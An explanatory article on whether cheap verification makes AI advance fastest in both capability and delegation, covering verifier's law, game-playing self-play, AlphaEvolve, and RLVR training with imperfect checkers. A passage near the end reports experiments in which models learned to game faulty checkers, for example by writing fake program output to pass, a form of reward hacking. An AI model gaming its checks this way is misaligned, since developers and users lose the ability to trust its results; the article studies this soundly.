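# Does cheap verification make a field advance fastest in both AI capability and delegation?

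## The claim and the terms it uses

In writing about artificial intelligence, verifiability is how easily a person or a machine can establish that a piece of work is good. Researchers and economists use it to explain why AI models do some work much better than other work, and to forecast which jobs people will delegate to them first. The usual explanation is that programming and mathematics lead because a machine can check a program or a proof, while strategic and creative work trails because no machine can check it. This explanation combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

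A company might give two jobs to an AI agent, which is an AI model that can use software tools and work through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The first job is to find and fix a bug that makes the company's billing program charge some customers twice. The company's programmers have already written a test suite, a set of small programs that run the billing code on sample orders and check the results against the correct amounts, and one of the tests fails because of the bug. After changing the code, the agent runs the suite again, and a minute later anyone can see whether the failing test now passes and whether the others still do.

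The other job is a strategy for entering the Brazilian market. The agent returns forty tidy pages, and their quality is hard to judge. A director who knows Brazil and a colleague could each spend two days on the document and reach different opinions. In about three years, sales figures might show who was right, unless the exchange rate or the competition has made them hard to interpret.

Giving either job to the agent is delegation, whether or not anybody checks the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which authority, responsibility and accountability are transferred along with the task. The simpler definition is enough for the argument about verifiability. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models checking as a further choice. The worker in the model does the job by hand, delegates it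 and verifies the result, or delegates it without verifying, depending on the resources each option takes and what it is likely to achieve.

The billing tests are an automatic checker, a program that scores an attempt without a person or a learned judge. Proof assistants, which check a formal mathematical proof line by line, are also automatic checkers, as are the rules of chess. An automatic checker lowers the verification cost, which is the time, money and expertise needed to establish whether a piece of work is good enough to rely on. For the bug fix, that cost is a minute of computing plus whatever the company paid its programmers to write the tests. For the strategy, it is two days of a director's time, and the result is still only an opinion. Judgment-heavy work, such as the strategy, is work whose quality is established by expert assessment or by consequences that arrive late.

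*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a person's cost of verifying a task as w × t / S, where t is the time until the outcome is known, S is the checker's stock of experience, and w is the value of an hour of the checker's time. The paper's two extremes for t are a compiler error, which appears within milliseconds of trying to build a program, and a venture capital investment, which takes years to prove itself. S is in the denominator because an experienced investor can foresee part of the outcome without waiting for it. But w rises with S, so the people who can check fastest may still be too expensive to ask.

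Automatic checkers are also useful for training models, long before any company delegates work to them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task many times, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A developer could turn the billing bug and its tests into such a training exercise, but nobody has a program that could score attempts at the Brazilian strategy.

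### Asymmetry of verification

The asymmetry of verification is the difference between how hard a piece of work is to do and how hard it is to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei gave examples in both directions in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates against the rules, but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is close to symmetrical, since the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Checking that every statement in an essay is true may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

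Asymmetry compares the effort of checking a task with the effort of doing it, so it differs from the effort of checking alone. The 900-digit sum has almost no asymmetry, yet a computer can both do and check it instantly. For training, it matters that checking takes little effort in absolute terms. A person deciding whether to delegate is more likely to compare the effort of checking with that of doing the job themselves.

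Neither quantity is fixed. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. A competition mathematics problem may be laborious to check from scratch, but an answer key makes it quick. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but with enough good test cases, as on the programming-exercise site Leetcode, a machine can quickly check every submitted solution. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones helps, but an answer missing from the list still has to be looked up.

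### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

The idea that AI depends on checking is older than today's language models. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argued that the key to a successful AI is its ability to tell for itself whether it is working correctly, because otherwise a person has to check and repair it. Wei tied the idea to reinforcement learning and stated it as the "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions.

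1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

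Noise here means false accepts, where a check passes bad work, and false rejects, where it fails good work. For example, if nobody wrote a test for refunds, the billing suite could falsely accept a repair that breaks them.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, meets all five conditions. Nobody disputes that smaller is better, a program can measure a packing quickly and measure many at once, the measurement is exactly what the problem asks for, and any two valid packings can be ranked by size. The problem resembles those on which Google ran AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. Most benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which developers compare models, lack the continuous reward because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems still yields a graded score.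 His basic reason for expecting the law to hold is that these conditions maximise how much a neural network learns. Training consists of many small adjustments, and under these conditions developers can make a lot of them, each carrying a lot of information.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's Autopilot, published a shorter list in *Verifiability* in November 2025. His list concerns how far an AI can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can reward each attempt.

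The lists overlap most at Karpathy's "efficient", which covers much of what Wei means by fast and scalable. They still differ slightly there, because Wei's conditions concern the check and Karpathy's concerns the attempt. A laboratory experiment that runs for a month and ends in a two-second reading is fast to verify but far too slow to practise on. Karpathy's "rewardable" makes explicit that a machine does the scoring. Wei doesn't quite say so, though a person could hardly do a check that takes seconds and handles many solutions at once.

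"Resettable" has no counterpart in Wei's list. An example from Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, suggests why it matters. AI models that write good code struggle to change the structure of a database spread over many machines while customers are using it. Beckett puts more weight on the missing feedback loop than on any shortage of training data. The chance to start over may be part of what is missing. A failed test run does no harm, but an engineer who corrupts live customer records cannot undo the damage and let the agent try again.

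Karpathy, in turn, omits three of Wei's conditions. He does not require agreement on what is good, low noise, or a graded score; some automated reward is enough. He can therefore count time spent watching videos as verifiable, alongside mathematics and code. Whether watch time meets Wei's conditions depends on the task, since it measures exactly how well videos keep people watching but is a noisy proxy for how good they are.

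### The argument in numbered premises

The case for a lasting divide between kinds of work needs four premises.

1. **Cheap checking speeds capability.** Where an automatic checker can score attempts, developers can train models on very large numbers of them, and the models improve faster than they do elsewhere.
2. **Cheap checking brings delegation sooner.** People hand over a task earlier when they can afford to find out whether the result is any good.
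3. **Each effect feeds the other.** Better models make more tasks worth delegating, and delegation brings in money and data that go into further training on the same kinds of task.
4. **Nothing else supplies judgment-heavy work with an equally good signal.** Other ways of improving a model at such work are weaker than training against an automatic checker.

The conclusion is that judgment-heavy work will lag for a long time in both how well models do it and how much of it people delegate.

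Wei's law is a strong version of premise 1, and Karpathy makes much the same claim in his essay. Economists state premise 2 most clearly. Catalini and colleagues hold that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered where people could verify the output in seconds, in chat, images and short pieces of code. Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar position by considering how to design delegation systems. They argue that a delegator can hand over mathematical proofs and formally verified code without trusting the other party, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted party or expensive oversight.

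Premise 3 describes a data flywheel, a loop in which use of a system yields data that improves it, which brings more use. Money can drive a similar loop. According to Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, laboratories build more training environments where a capability is economically valuable, and code is his example. The summary, which a language model drafted from his talk and which he published after reading it, gives a rough formula in which a spike in capability goes with verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. On that view, two equally checkable fields could advance at very different speeds. Catalini and colleagues add another mechanism, in which experts' reviews of AI output produce the data that trains their replacements.

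On premise 4, Karpathy says that progress on tasks without verification has to come from generalization, where skill gained on other tasks carries over, or from weaker means such as imitating human examples. Another possible method is a learned verifier, a model that developers train or prompt to score attempts where no automatic checker exists. Premise 4 is that these methods, even if they work, work less well than automatic checking and will continue to.

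The word "lasting" in the conclusion depends on that last premise. Premises 1 to 3 would give checkable work a head start, perhaps a widening one, but the remaining fields would begin to catch up if some other signal became good enough. A milder thesis is that checkable work gets only a head start. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy expects everything to be automatable eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

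### Verifiable, easy, well specified, objective

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating a task's verifiability, complexity, uncertainty and subjectivity as the same property. Tomašev and colleagues list them separately, and a task can be high in one and low in another.

A task can be *verifiable* even if nobody can solve it. In *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2025) uses the example of prime factorization, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 makes 8,051. For a suitably chosen six-hundred-digit number, a computer could also easily confirm the right answer, but no known method would find it in a practical amount of time. Keles observes that a wrong guess gives no indication of how wrong it is, so a model learns nothing from repeated attempts. He therefore revises his earlier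 slogan that verifiability is the limit, replacing "verifiability" with "verifiable progress".

A task is *easy* if it takes little effort to do, even if the result is hard to check. Any soccer fan can name a Dutch player, but someone who has never heard of the player may have trouble checking the answer. A task is *well specified* if somebody can write out the rules for doing it. Karpathy gives bookkeeping as an example of work that computers could take over in the 1980s for that reason. Verifiability is a weaker requirement, since a checker only has to recognise a good result and nobody has to know the steps that lead to it.

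An *objective* task has an answer that does not depend on taste. Whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy is an objective question, but checking the answer takes years. Tomašev and colleagues class the design of a compelling logo as highly subjective, yet the client may need only a few seconds to accept or reject it.

### Checks for machines and checks for people

The client's few seconds of checking are of little use for training, where a model may need scores for an enormous number of attempts. Premise 1 therefore requires checks that a machine can run very many times, whereas one look may provide the assurance a person needs to accept the work under premise 2. Catalini and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of tasks that someone can measure and codify cheaply enough for an agent to take over from the share whose results people can afford to verify.

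A person may also remain unconvinced after a program passes a machine's checks. Keles (2025) argues in *Verifiability is the Limit*, the essay whose slogan he later amended, that whoever asks for a program has to verify that it does what they intended. An agent can write tests as well as code, but passing those tests doesn't show that the program does what was intended until somebody confirms that the tests match the intention. Machine-checked proof has the same problem, because a correct proof that a program satisfies a theorem doesn't help if it is the wrong theorem. The manager with the billing bug faces a small version of this problem. After the tests pass, she still has to decide whether they are reason enough to let the new code charge real customers.

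Keles compares two kinds of programming that differ in whether people or machines can check the work more easily. A person can look at the visible part of a website and see almost at once where it differs from what they wanted, but programmers have struggled for thirty years to write good automated tests for it. A web server, the program that handles requests behind the screen, has nothing to look at. Checking it by hand means preparing inputs, sending them and inspecting what comes back, so writing automated tests is much easier. Premise 2 therefore implies that the visible part should be delegated to AI sooner, while premise 1 implies that the server is better for training AI.

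## Games and exact simulators as the first case

Programs could check board games automatically, with little computation, long before language models existed. A short program can list the legal moves in any backgammon or chess position, recognise the end of a game and determine the winner. The score is exact and final, and a new game can start as soon as the program resets the board. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, observed that a learner never has to handle a real board and can generate potentially unlimited practice. A single game meets all of Wei's five conditions except the graded score.

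Practice also requires an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so she can't tell from the results which of her attempts were better. In self-play, the program makes the moves for both sides, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner does. Self-play also guarantees some success from the start, because every game that isn't drawn has a winner, even when both sides move at random.

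### From backgammon to chess

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was an early success for self-play. Its neural network took a backgammon position as input and estimated how likely each side was to win. On each turn the program scored every legal move and chose the one with the best expected result. The difficulty was that the actual result arrived only at the end, with nothing to indicate which of the many moves had won or lost the game. Tesauro dealt with this through temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by means of the next one. After every move, the training procedure changed the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) by

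Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t.

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, and α is a small constant that sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇Yₖ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at move k. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction affects the estimates for earlier moves. At the end of the game, the true result replaces Yₜ₊₁. Over many games, the exact final score influences the estimates of earlier and earlier positions.

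The first networks began with random weights and played so badly that a game could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. After 200,000 games, a network given only raw board positions played about as well as Neurogammon, a program Tesauro had trained on human experts' games. Later versions reached master level after he added the hand-designed features that Neurogammon used to describe a position, so the strongest versions did not learn from the score alone. Version 2.1, which trained on 1.5 million games according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

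The rules of chess and Go provide an equally exact automatic checker, yet learning programs took much longer to reach the top in those games, so something other than checking held them back. In the mid-1990s, NeuroChess, which learned to predict the outcome of chess games, won 13% of its games against the conventional program GnuChess, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Tesauro suggested some reasons why backgammon was easier. The dice force a program to face a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program playing itself may see only a narrow range and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself. A small change to a backgammon position also tends to change the chance of winning only slightly, while in chess it can turn a win into a loss.

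Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, made the breakthrough in Go with AlphaGo. One of its networks proposed moves and another estimated who would win. The developers first trained the move network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through self-play. During a match, a tree search explored possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that the move network favoured. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, after several months of training, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

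In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dispensed with the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with only the rules. Its single network took a position and produced p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search ran 1,600 simulations and arrived at its own move probabilities, π, which were usually much better than the network's. When the game ended, the rules supplied the result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

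(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second grows as the network's moves diverge from those of the search. The third discourages large values of the weights θ, with c setting how strongly. The second term gave the network something to learn from at every move, instead of only one result per game.

To compare practice with imitation, the researchers also trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert moves. It was better at predicting what humans would play, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This is the most direct support for premise 1 in the history of these programs, because it holds the architecture constant and replaces human examples with scored practice.

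AlphaZero applied almost the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The AlphaGo Zero figures below come from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, and the AlphaZero figures come from Silver, Hubert and colleagues. AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master, which used human data as well as self-play, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

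| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (larger network) | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
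| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's short training times understate the computation it used, because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating the games. Chess programs built on the knowledge of human grandmasters had been strong enough to beat a world champion since 1997, and AlphaZero added a way to surpass them without that knowledge. Hours of perfectly scored practice at one game produced skill only at that game, so AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

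### Search against an exact scorer

Some mathematical problems resemble games in that a program can score any proposed answer exactly. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven (Google DeepMind, 2022). Applying his method twice over gives a procedure for 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. A computer can confirm that a proposed procedure always gives the right product, and then count the multiplications. Google DeepMind's system AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning to search for shorter procedures and found one with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

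*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) takes a more general approach. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more numerical scores. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and gives it to a language model, along with other past attempts and their scores. The language model proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs the changed program, scores it and stores the result. Later rounds build mostly on the better programs, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. If the language model suggests a mistaken change, the resulting program scores badly.

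For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved programs that search for faster algorithms. The evaluation scored each program on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on how often it reached that number from different random starts. A program could therefore raise its score by becoming more reliable, before it found anything new. One resulting program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for a method that also extends to larger matrices was 49, which had stood for 56 years. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

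AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so its users can use around 100 hours of computing to score each one. Wei's requirement that a check take a few seconds is too strict for this kind of search. But the loop improves the stored programs, not the language model. Wei compares it to overfitting, which is usually a fault because the model has learned its practice problems too closely, and adds that this does no harm when a single unsolved problem is worth solving. An exact scorer can thus lead to a discovery without improving the model's capability, which is the subject of premise 1.

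Other groups have since built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a wider range of mathematics, lists three open-source counterparts. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) extends the method to engineering, using it on code that computes on data without decrypting it. These systems still depend on somebody writing a good evaluation function. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. That labour is part of the work of verification, even if each check afterwards takes few resources.

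### Where an exact check is not enough

A computer can check any number of proposed factorizations of a six-hundred-digit number by multiplying the factors. Keles argues that practice still doesn't help, because two wrong answers are equally wrong and a model learns nothing by comparing them, whereas it can learn by comparing two Go moves by the games that follow them. He doesn't count it as getting better at factoring if a model learns to divide and then works through a known factoring procedure step by step. A model that improves at chess learns patterns at a higher level than the steps of a search procedure, and nobody knows of similar patterns for factoring large numbers.

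Starting with easier examples would not help. A model could practise factoring four-digit numbers and often succeed, but no known pattern would carry over to six hundred digits. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so factoring doesn't strictly contradict it. But that condition makes the law less useful for forecasting, because people often don't know in advance which checkable problems a model could solve with a practical amount of effort. Keles's condition, "verifiable progress", includes the missing requirement.

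In other tasks a solution is within reach, but a beginner almost never finds one by chance. The Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* keeps an exact score, but early learning programs rarely scored any points. The player must climb ladders and get past a moving skull to reach a key before earning any points, and a program pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far. An attempt that ends one step from the key scores zero, the same as one that ends at the first jump.

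Tesauro saw a similar danger in board games without dice, where two random players might repeat the same moves forever, so the network would never receive a result. In backgammon, the dice and the forward movement of the pieces bring even random games to an end. To avoid endless chess games, AlphaZero's developers stopped any game that reached a maximum length and scored it as a draw.

Robots that practise in a simulator get instant resets and exact scores, but the scores measure only what happens in the simulator. If the simulator gets the floor's friction slightly wrong, it may reward a way of walking that makes the real robot fall over. That is a false accept, and more practice in the same simulator will not expose it. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a simulator can reproduce the game exactly. In 1995, Tesauro expected this difficulty in both robot control and financial trading,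 where a learner might have only a fixed record of past prices. He recommended starting with tasks that a simulator could capture almost completely, such as planning a robot's route, and leaving motor control for later.

A check that is exact and easy to run is therefore not enough for learning. Some attempts must already succeed, or the check must show partial progress. Either way, what the system learns must carry over to harder cases and outside the simulator. Self-play meets the first requirement in board games, since one side wins every game that isn't drawn. AlphaEvolve's evaluation of matrix multiplication showed partial progress by rewarding reliability. For other tasks, developers have to find their own way to produce some early successes or measure partial progress.

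Games can support only premise 1. Nobody needed to delegate chess, and the programs generated their own practice games, so they didn't need customers to supply data. The closest thing to delegation was using a program for analysis. By 1995, backgammon experts were choosing between two moves by having TD-Gammon play out the position after each one thousands of times, and most accepted the answer even where it contradicted established opinion. Checking an answer by hand would hardly have been practical, and Tesauro attributes their trust to the program's strong play.

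## How an automatic checker trains a model

In board games, self-play supplies the early successes that a learner needs. For a language model, they come from earlier training to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting base model can already solve some mathematics and programming problems some of the time before any reinforcement learning begins, and an answer key or a test suite can identify the attempts that worked.

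Two projects helped establish RLVR as a standard method. Tülu 3, an openly published 2024 recipe for further training a base model, included it. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, used it on a large scale, and its developers showed that they could apply it directly to a base model without first training on worked examples. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call large-scale RLVR the key driver of the gains that DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and similar models made on difficult mathematics and programming problems, but they question the nature of those gains.

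### One round of training

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of GRPO into four steps.

1. Sample: the model makes a group of independent attempts at the same problem.
2. Score: the checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Compare: the training procedure turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group.
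4. Update: the procedure changes the model's weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the billing bug and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because the formula gives rarer results more weight.

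The update to the weights θ is

Δθ = η × (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

G is the number of attempts, η sets the size of the step, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt yᵢ given problem x. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes that attempt more likely. Developers usually also limit how much one update can change the model.

Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing repair also renames a variable for no reason, the update makes both the repair and the renaming more likely. Over many attempts, pointless changes appear in failures about as often as in passes, so their effects mostly cancel. But the method needs many attempts to separate useful steps from the rest.

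Automatic checking makes it practical to score the large number of attempts that training requires. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 512 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 200 steps. That is about 1.6 million scored attempts in a run that is small by commercial standards. A person who spent one minute scoring each attempt would need more than 27,000 hours.

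When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, and the computing time is wasted. This is the same difficulty as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it is why developers look for problems that a model solves only some of the time.

A checker that supplies the right answer as well as a verdict can get around this. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model write short programs in the language Lua and predict what they would print. An interpreter, the software that runs the programs, produced the true output. Schröder then trained the model on the true outputs of programs it had got wrong at least once in four tries, so it could learn even from programs it never predicted correctly. Over three rounds, accuracy on a newly drawn exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, although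 the first round contributed almost nothing and the same approach showed no gain on larger programming tasks. Most checkers cannot help in this way because they don't produce the right answer; a test suite, for example, can reject a repair but can't write a correct one.

### Errors in the checker

Suppose a checker passes good work with probability t and bad work with probability f. The false reject rate is then 1 − t, and the false accept rate is f. If a fraction p of the model's attempts are good, the expected reward is

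tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

Suppose a checker passes correct work with probability t and incorrect work with probability f, and each pass earns the model a reward of 1. The model's expected reward is f even if all its work is wrong, and it rises with accuracy in proportion to t − f. With a perfect checker, raising accuracy by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.1. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, it raises the reward by 0.07. If t equals f, a pass carries no information about quality, and if t is below f, training favours bad work.

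Rad and colleagues work out what this does to GRPO. In their model, accuracy changes at the rate

η × (t − f)/σ × p²(1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as t − f is positive, accuracy keeps rising towards the level it would reach with a perfect checker, and the errors only slow it down. They tested the prediction by corrupting the scores while training a small model to write Python code. Accuracy on new problems rose when t − f was above zero and fell when it was below. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive ways of correcting the training signal for such errors when developers can estimate how often they happen.

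This is reassuring if the errors are random. But f depends on both the checker and the model's answers, and training changes those answers. If one kind of bad answer reliably passes, the model can learn to produce it more often.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*) planted faults of this sort in an otherwise perfect checker for long decimal sums. One fault rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and later reached about the same accuracy as usual. Another fault accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the groups contained hardly any failures to learn from, and accuracy stalled.

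Two other faults made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", a model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", the model began writing something like a program followed by made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. This is a small-scale example of reward hacking. The initial error rates did not predict which faults would do the most damage, since a fault that seldom mattered at the start could still ruin the training. So t − f describes the direction of learning at a given moment, but a developer cannot rely on one measurement of it for the rest of the run.

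### Flawed tests in real training data

SWE-Gym is a collection of programming tasks drawn from public software projects. Each task gives an agent a project's code and an issue, a written description of a bug or missing feature. The tests, which the agent cannot see, come from the change that originally resolved the issue. The original fix was confirmed to pass these tests, and the unrepaired code to fail them. This does not establish whether the tests accept every other correct fix or reject every incorrect one.

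In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited the collection by having two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine every check that a fix must newly satisfy. When either model flagged a possible false reject, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected an alternative that the models judged reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that would fail correct work. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the issue left the required detail open.

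One task was to add a warning about an outdated feature, but the issue didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the original sentence, while four others failed only because their wording differed. The advantage formula therefore rewarded the model for matching the original wording.

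To measure false accepts, the researchers collected 1,854 distinct fixes that had passed the tests. They counted a fix as wrong only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script demonstrated something it had broken. They found 484 wrong fixes, or 26%. This is probably an underestimate, because the method misses fixes that are merely incomplete, and another 37% remained undecided.

To test whether cleaning the tests helped, the researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model with GRPO on several sets of 512 tasks, three times on each set. For the audited set, they excluded or repaired tasks with false rejects and matched the difficulty to that of the original set. They then measured the share of tasks the models solved on two benchmarks that had no software projects in common with the training data.

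| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks plus tests against false accepts | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored higher than models trained on the original tasks, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. On each benchmark, results from individual runs in the two groups overlapped, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on original tasks.

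Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, a common precaution that takes much less work, gave no such gain. Of these tasks, 74% had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But a task on which every attempt fails produces zero advantages, so its bad tests do little harm. The harm comes from flawed tasks that the model sometimes passes. These stayed in the training set and supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned anything.

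In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false rejects mainly caused delay. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can learn to avoid a formatting mark but cannot work out what an arbitrary hidden test requires. The coding runs also lasted only 80 steps, so even a delay could have lowered the final scores.

The extra tests against false accepts made no detectable difference. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught only about a quarter of the false accepts, so most of the bad rewards remained. Some wrong fixes also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so the benchmark scores could not show whether the model had begun to write fewer of them. The result is weak evidence that false accepts are harmless.

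The study gives mixed support for premise 1. Training on a set of tasks still added three points on one benchmark even though many of the tasks were flawed, so a flawed automatic checker can be useful. On the other benchmark, training added nothing until somebody had paid for the audit, which is part of the cost of verification, like writing the tests.

### What more training buys

If cheap checking makes a field advance quickly, more of it should keep producing gains. Cheng and colleagues compared two formulas for how a score R depends on training compute C. The first is

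R(C) = R₀ + B log(C / C₀),

in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The second is an S-shaped curve that rises in a similar way for a while and then levels off. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the steady rise, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but shakier for coding and planning.

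Doubling compute tests a forecast over only a small range. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results for runs with up to a hundred times as much compute, but it did so in two game environments, without language models. The evidence here includes no test over a comparable range for language models, so the compute experiments show that returns continue for some time but not where they end.

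Compute can go into different things. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separately varied the number of environments, tasks and repeated attempts. An environment is the software in which an agent works, including its tools, its rules and the checker. They defined the error L as −log of the success rate and fitted

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, K is a constant and L∞ is the error that no amount of D removes. A larger α means that extra data of that kind helps more. The last column below follows from the formula.

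| What the developer doubles | α (8-billion-parameter model, mathematics and code) | Removable error eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | about 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | about 16% |
| Attempts at each task in each environment | 0.11 | about 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, training method and type of work, though no model had more than 14 billion parameters. Two runs with equal compute finished 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently. Adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

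This complicates the link between cheap checks and fast progress. Cheap checks mostly make it affordable to repeat attempts, which had the lowest return. Adding a new environment helped most, but somebody has to build each environment and its checker. Software can do some of that work. He and colleagues found that generated environments could outnumber real ones by about nine to one before results began to worsen. Even so, a field where it is easy to build many different checkable settings may advance faster than one with a single excellent checker.

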